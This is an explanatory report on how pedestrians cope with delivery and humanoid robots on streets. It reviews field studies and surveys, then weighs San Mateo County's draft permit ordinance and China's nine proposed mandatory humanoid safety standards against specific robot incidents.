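*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) examines how people behave around moving robots. The researchers followed Starship's delivery robots through the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton, recording about 12 hours of video on three days between August 2022 and March 2023. Pelikan also spent a week watching the robots in Tallinn, Estonia.

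Most pedestrians barely looked at the robots, but they constantly made room for them. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. A restaurant worker taking in a delivery pulled his trolley aside and waited until the robot had passed to put down a traffic cone. A window cleaner stopped work to clear a path, and when the robot slowed down, he said "hurry up" and gave it a small kick. Someone who saw only the kick on video might have counted it among the attacks on robots in Chicago.

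Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work". The robot's operator doesn't pay for it and probably doesn't notice it, because the trip looks successful from a control room. They add that accommodation "does not imply acceptance". Someone who steps aside may be polite, indifferent or annoyed, and the film seldom shows which.

A street with a robot in it sometimes feels safe. *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025), a later analysis of the same fieldwork, describes a person pushing a buggy who steers toward the shopfronts to let a robot by, has to stop completely, and blows out their cheeks in exasperation. Most English pedestrians would have let the buggy go first. The paper's count of about six hours of video is probably due to two cameras filming the same events.

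Robots that stop suddenly cause a different problem, as the mobility scooter user in West Hollywood found. In Northampton, a robot braked hard as it drove over floor markings, and the person walking behind threw out an arm to keep their balance. There was no obstacle a pedestrian could have seen.

Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, found the same difficulty indoors. They filmed two cleaning robots, one hip-high and one chest-high, for six hours at a large European airport, selected 40 episodes and transcribed 22 in detail. In one, a robot stopped in front of a mother and child, who waited and then walked around it. The robot then set off into their new path, and the mother had to pull the child along to get clear. In another, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second customers in a café queue. The customers moved apart, but the robot hesitated and then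 went around the other side, where the third customer had to step out of its way.

The robots in these clips hit nobody. Brown and colleagues chose the episodes partly because something had gone wrong, so the clips illustrate problems but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts where delivery robots had been running for more than a year. The robots rarely moved aside for anyone. They sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request, and people got out of the way. In the busier district, with some 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, near-collisions were frequent because the robots came up only to an adult's knee and people were looking ahead or talking on the phone. In the quieter district, people stopped to watch the robots, fiddled with their antennas and opened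 their food compartments.

A humanoid would be easier to see in that crowd, but it would need more room. If a 1.3-meter-tall humanoid walks down the middle of a 2.5-meter-wide sidewalk, anyone who passes it on the sidewalk is close enough to be hit if it falls.

### Counting the close calls

The most systematic count of close encounters between delivery robots and people comes from Northern Arizona University, where Starship began deliveries in 2019. In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 187 hours of video from ten busy places on campus. They looked for times when a robot and a person crossed the same spot within five seconds of each other, excluding cases where the person had deliberately engaged with the robot.

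They found 201 such encounters, a little over one per hour of video. They classed the 40 with a gap of 1.5 seconds or less as dangerous, and 38 of those involved pedestrians. Twelve had a gap of zero, meaning that the two collided or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot. The more serious encounters clustered where paths were narrow or crossed.

"Dangerous" is a strong word for some of these. The threshold comes from research on cyclists and turning cars, but a Starship robot moves at 4 miles per hour, covering 2.7 meters in 1.5 seconds. At that speed, a person stepping in front of it might not feel threatened.

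Gehrke and colleagues also surveyed 522 people on campus, 96 percent of them aged 18 to 24. Although 71 percent had changed their path because of a robot, 61 percent were comfortable or very comfortable sharing paths with robots as pedestrians, and only 12 percent were uncomfortable. Of those who had changed their path, 57 percent were comfortable, compared with 73 percent of those who hadn't. Having to step aside evidently bothers some people, but most of these students put up with it.

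Cyclists were less relaxed. Among the 268 respondents who rated their comfort on a bicycle, 28 percent were comfortable and 32 percent uncomfortable.

### Surveys and familiarity

No national survey appears to have asked people about humanoids on ordinary sidewalks. Koetsier (2026), in *People Don’t Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens*, reports a national survey in which 78 percent of respondents were negative about humanoids, but he introduces it with the prospect of a robot roommate. People may feel differently about a humanoid in their home than about one on the street.

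The broadest recent study is an international survey of adults and children by Hexagon, a technology company that develops its own humanoid. Published in June 2026, it found that 68 percent of adults would want robots to do heavy lifting, while 12 percent would choose one to provide care. AZoRobotics' *People Want Robots in Warehouses and Factories, not Hospitals or Schools* (2026) gives the main result in its title. An AI-generated digest on the Chinese news site DoNews adds that half of adults supported robots for public cleaning and for answering questions, and that 28 percent preferred a mechanical look while 22 percent preferred a human-like one. Robots doing either of these public jobs have an obvious use, unlike one walking with its owner.

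The same digest reports that 75 percent of people in China had come into contact with robots and that 63 percent would accept one at home, compared with 32 percent in Britain. Contact could make people more accepting, but the two countries differ in much more than contact, since China also makes most of the world's humanoids and promotes them heavily.

The Arizona survey provides better evidence, because everyone in it lived with the same robots. Gehrke and colleagues showed respondents a video of a pedestrian dodging a robot one second before they would have collided, and asked how comfortable they would be. In a statistical model that held other answers constant, people who ordered from the robots at least twice a month had about 1.4 times the odds of giving a higher comfort rating, while people who had changed their path because of a robot had about 40 percent lower odds.

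Familiarity therefore seems to make customers more accepting of the robots and people who have to walk around them less accepting. The survey can't prove this, since people who already like robots are more likely to order from them. But it would fit Chicago, where one mother found the robots cute until they multiplied on her sidewalk, and where most respondents to a ward survey opposed expansion. It is also a bad sign for privately owned humanoids, because a passer-by gets no service from a hobbyist's G1 and may mostly experience it as something to walk around.

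### Measures that researchers have tested

Moving aside early helps people feel safe around a robot. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study for a delivery robot in apartment buildings, in which a hidden person controlled the robot as it met ten participants in a straight corridor. Participants felt less safe when the robot dodged abruptly at 2 or 4 meters. They preferred it to drift to the side well in advance, but 6 meters was still uncomfortably close, and at 10 meters some found the movement confusing. The designers settled on 8 meters. With the robot moving at 1 meter per second and a person walking at 1.4, the two would meet a little over three seconds later. An empty corridor leaves room to move aside at that distance, but on a shopping street there would usually be someone else within 8 meters.

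Slowing down helps too. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which people wanted more space and reported less comfort the faster a robot moved, and felt more uncomfortable the closer it passed.

Making a robot's intentions clearer is a less reliable way to make people feel safe. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which people worked with a robot called HERB. When its movements were designed to be easy to read, people needed 33 percent less time to work out its goal, but they felt no safer. For the Seoul respondents who complained that they couldn't tell what a humanoid would do, clearer movements might help them avoid a collision but still leave them afraid of a fall.

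*Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) reports a trial in which a street robot, secretly steered by two researchers, signaled its uncertainty to passers-by when it was stuck. In 15.5 hours, people stepped in to help 29 times, 17 of those times in groups. Strangers understood the signal and responded, but it gave them one more job to do for the robot. It would also be a poor idea for a humanoid that is about to lose its balance, because it would bring people closer.

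Limiting what a robot records may reassure people, although the evidence is thin. In *From Framework to Reliable Practice*, Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos (2025) put a robot receptionist with masked cameras in a Norwegian college. Of 35 students and staff who tried it, 85 percent rated it positively on privacy and 80 percent on physical safety. The study did not compare masked with unmasked cameras, and the participants had volunteered to use the robot. Accessibility scored lowest, at 61 percent, partly because the screen was at an awkward height for wheelchair users.

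## Two attempts to write rules for humanoids: San Mateo County and China

Researchers can work out how early a robot should step aside, but operators don't have to follow their advice. In 2026 two governments began work on rules for humanoids. San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, wants businesses to get a permit before they use a humanoid. China's industry ministry plans standards that every humanoid sold in the country would have to meet. The county's rules would apply to businesses that use the robots, and China's mainly to the companies that make them, so both would largely leave out private owners.

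### San Mateo County's permit

County supervisor Ray Mueller proposed the rules after discussing AI's effect on jobs and hearing about humanoids in Asia. The proposal concerns "untethered, autonomous or semi-autonomous humanoid robots in commercial environments", such as restaurants and shops (Cartwright, 2026, *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*).

"Untethered" excludes a robot that stays plugged in, like the Pepper in the German library. "Semi-autonomous" could cover nearly any humanoid, because software keeps it balanced even when a person steers. "Commercial environments" excludes private homes and, on an ordinary reading, an owner walking a robot through the park.

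The Board of Supervisors unanimously approved Mueller's resolution on August 11. The resolution directed county staff to draft an ordinance but didn't yet require anything of businesses. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) nevertheless listed permits and emergency kill switches among the "new requirements".

Mueller wanted applicants to show that their robots had a kill switch, met sanitation and disability access standards, and had no active recalls or pattern of catastrophic failure. A trained person would have to supervise each robot on site at all times.

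Two of these conditions need more work. Because a humanoid falls when it loses power, the county would have to specify a stop that ends with the robot sitting or kneeling. The failure condition depends on a record of failures, but no public agency appears to count humanoid accidents, so a county clerk would have to rely on press reports and what the maker discloses.

### Fires, fees and jobs

Mueller's main safety argument was about batteries. He serves on the county's Emergency Services Council, where he had seen the effects of thermal runaway. This happens when an overheated battery cell produces heat faster than it can lose it and sets off the cells next to it. Richard Seguine, a spokesman for the firefighters' union, told the board that such fires burn hotter than ordinary ones, release more toxins and need special equipment. Mueller wants permit fees to pay for that equipment so that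 taxpayers don't have to.

The fires he cited involved e-bikes, laptops and cars. A G1's battery holds about as much energy as an e-bike's and less than a hundredth of an electric car's, so battery size is a weak reason to single out humanoids. The location of a fire is a better reason, because a shop would probably charge its robot indoors, and Mueller warned that robots could get in the way of an evacuation. A 35-kilogram robot that had fallen across a doorway would do that even if it hadn't caught fire.

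The fees may not raise much at first. If a piece of equipment cost $50,000 and lasted ten years, 200 permits could pay for it at $25 a year each, but with only ten permits, each would have to cost $500 a year. A business could also argue that a fee for fire equipment is a tax. California's constitution lets a county charge the reasonable cost of issuing permits and carrying out inspections, but a charge beyond such costs can count as a tax, which needs voters' approval.

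The other argument for the rules was about jobs. Mueller expects robots to take service work, which would leave the county with more people to support and less tax revenue. He also wants to know which companies lay people off, and told KQED that such data "is like gold to public agencies". Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council, who backed him, said pilot deployments had already begun in home cleaning, manufacturing and warehouses, and asked who would be accountable when something went wrong.

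Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thought it reasonable to start considering legislation, but he said robots that can do practical tasks were at least ten years away because there is too little data to train them. He estimated that the text used to train large language models amounts to 100,000 years of material, while the largest dataset for humanoids covers about one year.

That gap could close faster than its size suggests. If 100,000 robots each recorded eight hours of work a day, they would collect about 33,000 years of data annually, and China expects to build that many humanoids in 2026. But robots that dance or wave at customers produce little data on handling objects, the skill Goldberg finds lacking.

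His forecast also matters more for jobs than for safety. The humanoids that kicked children in Urumqi and Xiangyang needed only good balance and a stored routine, not practical skill.

Holly Elmore of Pause AI, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, welcomed the county's caution but told ABC7 San Francisco that it is hard to foresee everything that could go wrong. Mueller told KQED that he wasn't trying to ban the technology or even put guardrails on it, which is hard to reconcile with the condition that a trained person must watch every robot at all times.

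### The September draft

The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) reported that the county's supervisors advanced a draft ordinance by 4 votes to 0 on September 15. Final adoption was still pending three days later, and no outlet appears to have reported a final vote since. The ordinance would take effect 30 days after that vote.

The draft no longer covers only humanoids. According to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026), it covers robots with rechargeable lithium-ion batteries that use cameras or sensors and work with some autonomy in places open to workers or the public. Read literally, that includes a supermarket's robotic floor cleaner. The broader definition is better for safety because a business can't avoid the permit by arguing that its machine lacks hands or a head. But the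 same conditions then have to suit both machines that stop safely when they lose power and machines that fall over.

Businesses would have to disclose information about the robot's safety and its manufacturer and submit an assessment of its economic impact. For each worker the robot displaces, they would choose one of three options:

- move the worker to another job with at least equal pay
- give 60 days' notice and severance
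- pay a "County Automation Impact Fee" into a retraining fund

Press accounts of the draft don't mention the on-site supervisor, so it is unclear whether the draft kept that condition. They don't mention liability insurance either, which Pennsylvania requires for delivery robots.

The job provisions would do little about the robots that have hurt people so far. A humanoid that dances at a shop opening seldom replaces a worker, so its owner would have almost nothing to report in the economic assessment. Protecting the public from these robots would depend on the safety part of the permit.

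The ordinance applies only in unincorporated areas, the parts of the county outside its 20 cities, and most residents live in the cities. A shop in North Fair Oaks, an unincorporated neighborhood beside Redwood City, would need a permit for its robot, but a competitor across the city line would not. The cities could copy the ordinance. Mueller expects the state or federal government to regulate humanoids eventually, and a state law could override the county's, as Pennsylvania's law on delivery robots overrides city rules.

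A private owner who walks an R1 in public would need no permit, because the draft covers only businesses. The rule is less clear for owners who earn money from the walk. The G1 owner in Miami, who charges for party appearances, would probably count as a business. A teenager with a monetized video channel might too, but the county could enforce the rule only if it learned about him.

### China's plans for nine mandatory standards

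On December 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published nine proposed projects for mandatory humanoid standards. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments from December 3 to 9, using a form for feedback on starting a standard. The consultation is therefore about whether China should write these standards, and finished rules are not yet close.

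If the projects are approved, drafting groups write the texts, and the public normally gets at least 60 days to comment on each. Chinese procedure usually allows up to two years between approval and a final text, so a project approved in early 2027 could run until early 2029. Makers normally get some time to adapt after publication.

Mandatory standards are worth waiting for because, unlike ISO standards, they bind companies directly. Chinese law prohibits making, selling or importing a product that does not meet them.

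*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects of all nine. The right-hand column below is inferred from those subjects and earlier incidents, and is not the ministry's description.

| Planned standard | Problem it could address |
|---|---|
| Electrical safety | shocks and battery fires |
| Mechanical safety | falls, kicks and trapped fingers |
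| Chargers | fires during charging |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | radio interference that upsets sensors or the remote control |
| Cryptography | intruders taking over a robot |
| Sensitive personal data | recordings of passers-by's faces and voices |
| Data recording | missing evidence after an accident |
| Whole-machine management | keeping track of a robot from factory to scrapyard |
| Ethics | deception, emotional dependence, unwanted contact |

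Mechanical safety is the most important of these for pedestrians. Its drafters will face the same problem with emergency stops as ISO's working group. A rule requiring every robot to sit before switching off would protect bystanders more than the entire ethics standard, which has drawn far more press attention.

The nine are part of a larger program. In August the ministry released a draft guide to humanoid standards, open for comment until September 23, that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies putting them into practice. Xinhua reported that the standards would cover parts, software, complete robots, applications, safety and ethics, a way of grading what a robot can do, and a system of unique identifiers. In its summary, Xinhua singled out applications in industrial settings and did not mention streets.

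### What the ethics standard would require

The ministry intends the ethics standard for robots that work close to people in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. In early December, Xinhua summarized the standard's planned content.

A robot would have to indicate that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. This would matter for lifelike machines, such as the long-haired guide robot that frightened a visitor to a Nanjing hospital, but few people would mistake an R1 for a human. On the street, it would be more useful for a robot to show whether a person is steering it, so that bystanders know whom to address.

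The user would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand. This makes sense in elderly care, where a robot might wash or lift its user. In a public place, the person touched is often not the user, so this wording would let an owner consent for a stranger. The drafters could fix this by requiring confirmation from whoever the robot is about to touch. The robot would then need to recognize which contacts are intimate, which is difficult when a person is steering it through a crowd.

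Each robot would carry a unique code that no one can alter, so that investigators can trace an incident to those responsible. Because the code identifies only the robot, the authorities also need a register that links it to the current owner and is updated when the robot is resold or rented. Bystanders have to be able to read the code too. Humanoids could broadcast it, as drones in the United States and the European Union already broadcast an identification signal that a phone can pick up.

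The standard would also set out the responsibilities of developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Private owners aren't on that list, so they would have duties only if the final text counted them as operators.

Other provisions limit emotional companionship. Robots would need a one-touch control to turn off their emotional mode and could not encourage users to become dependent on them. These rules protect lonely people at home and have little bearing on passers-by.

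The data rules apply in both places. They require informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted biometric data, deletion within set time limits and permanent erasure when a robot is scrapped. The deletion deadlines could conflict with the planned standard on data recording. The family in Xiangyang was still asking for the robot's logs months after the kick, and a short deletion deadline could have let the company erase them legally.

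The clash is avoidable, because the most useful evidence contains no pictures. Suppose a robot records the position and motor force of 30 joints, at 4 bytes per value, 100 times a second. That comes to

30 × 2 × 4 × 100 = 24,000 bytes per second,

or about 86 megabytes an hour. A robot used for two hours a day would fill about 5 gigabytes a month, which fits on a cheap memory card. The commands from the controller would add almost nothing. The standard could require makers to keep this log for a year or more while deleting video within days.

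According to Stan, the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what their machines can do, and Unitree's robots appear in many of the incidents that the standards ought to prevent. They also have a reason to prefer rules that place duties on operators rather than manufacturers, and it will be worth checking whether the published texts do so.

### Hangzhou's traffic robots

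Chinese cities have put humanoids on the street without waiting for the standards. Traffic police in Hangzhou, Unitree's home city, put 15 on duty around West Lake on May 1, in time for the holiday crowds (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). The robots work alongside human officers for eight to nine hours a day.

The robots make traffic gestures in time with the signals, steer pedestrians and cyclists away from violations, and give tourists directions. They also record offenses on camera and send the files to a police center, where a person decides what to do. They can't issue fines or detain anyone. Popa notes that this keeps the arrangement within Chinese law, which gives coercive powers to officers, and avoids the question of what happens when a machine identifies the wrong person.

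The second point is only partly right. An officer may approve a convincing file without much thought, so a wrong identification could still lead to a fine. The limit on enforcement also doesn't reduce the risk of directing traffic, since a cyclist who follows a robot's mistaken gesture can ride into a car.

Even so, the arrangement settles several matters that privately owned humanoids leave open. The robots have a stated job in a known place, the police clearly operate them, and officers stand nearby. Anyone a robot hurts or wrongly accuses knows where to complain. The ethics standard names public services, so it would probably cover these robots, but San Mateo's draft is written for businesses and would probably not apply to a police department.

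### The Urumqi kick under both sets of rules

Under San Mateo County's draft rules, an amusement park in an unincorporated area would have needed a permit for the clown-wigged robot's performance. The Almanac describes the draft as covering robots that operate partly without human control. A robot whose kick staff can start but not redirect fits that description well, even if the park argued that a stored routine isn't autonomous.

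The permit would not necessarily have prevented the kick. A kill switch could not have stopped the robot safely once the kick had started. Staff were already present, so an on-site supervisor would have helped only if trained to keep children several meters back. The condition about past failures might not have stopped the robot either, because a G1 working as designed has not failed, and the similar accident in Xiangyang received little press coverage until August.

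A more useful condition would be a minimum distance or a rigid fence at any show that includes kicks. Inspectors could check for a fence before the show, and the county could withdraw the permit of a business that had none. If a child were injured, a breach of the condition would also help the family prove negligence in court.

China's mechanical safety standard could prevent such a kick by requiring the robot to check for people within reach before it starts. That would protect children even at shows with careless organizers. But the drafters may not include this requirement, and new product standards normally apply only to machines made after they take effect. Makers have already shipped tens of thousands of humanoids, and Unitree would have to add the check to its older robots through software updates.

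A data log would have shown when staff started the routine and whether anyone tried to stop it. The identifier would have shown the robot's model, which the AI Incident Database could describe only as a likely G1. Neither would have protected the boy, but the log would have helped the family in Xiangyang only if the standard had given victims access to it.

### The Cologne robot under both sets of rules

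San Mateo's permit would barely have covered the Cologne incident. The suspected owner was a 16-year-old who had the robot on a public street. Even if the county had treated his streaming as a business, he could have met the requirement to have a person on site, because he and his companion were standing next to the robot. The requirement depends on a supervisor who wants to prevent harm, but police in Cologne suspect the two people supervising the robot of causing it.

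China's standards would not have covered the robot either, even if they had been in force. Under Chinese law, the sales contract sets the technical requirements for exported goods, so a robot sold to a German buyer needn't meet China's mandatory standards. The European Union's machinery regulation will set the binding safety rules in Germany. Makers may still build a single version for every market if that is cheaper, and German buyers would then get the recorder and the identifier.

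Even if the R1 had met all nine standards, the rule requiring confirmation before intimate contact would not have protected the girl, because the owner, as the user, could have given the confirmation himself. A rule requiring the girl's consent might have blocked the thrusting gestures if the robot's software could recognize them, but it probably could not have stopped someone from steering the robot into her. The standing notice that the machine was a robot would have given her no new information.

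The identifier, like a registration number, would have added little, but the recorder would have made a large difference. A log of the controller's commands would show whether someone had steered the robot live or started a stored movement. If it recorded when the owner taught the robot its gestures, it could also show whether he had planned them. A logged command to turn away just before the collision could clear him of part of the accusation.
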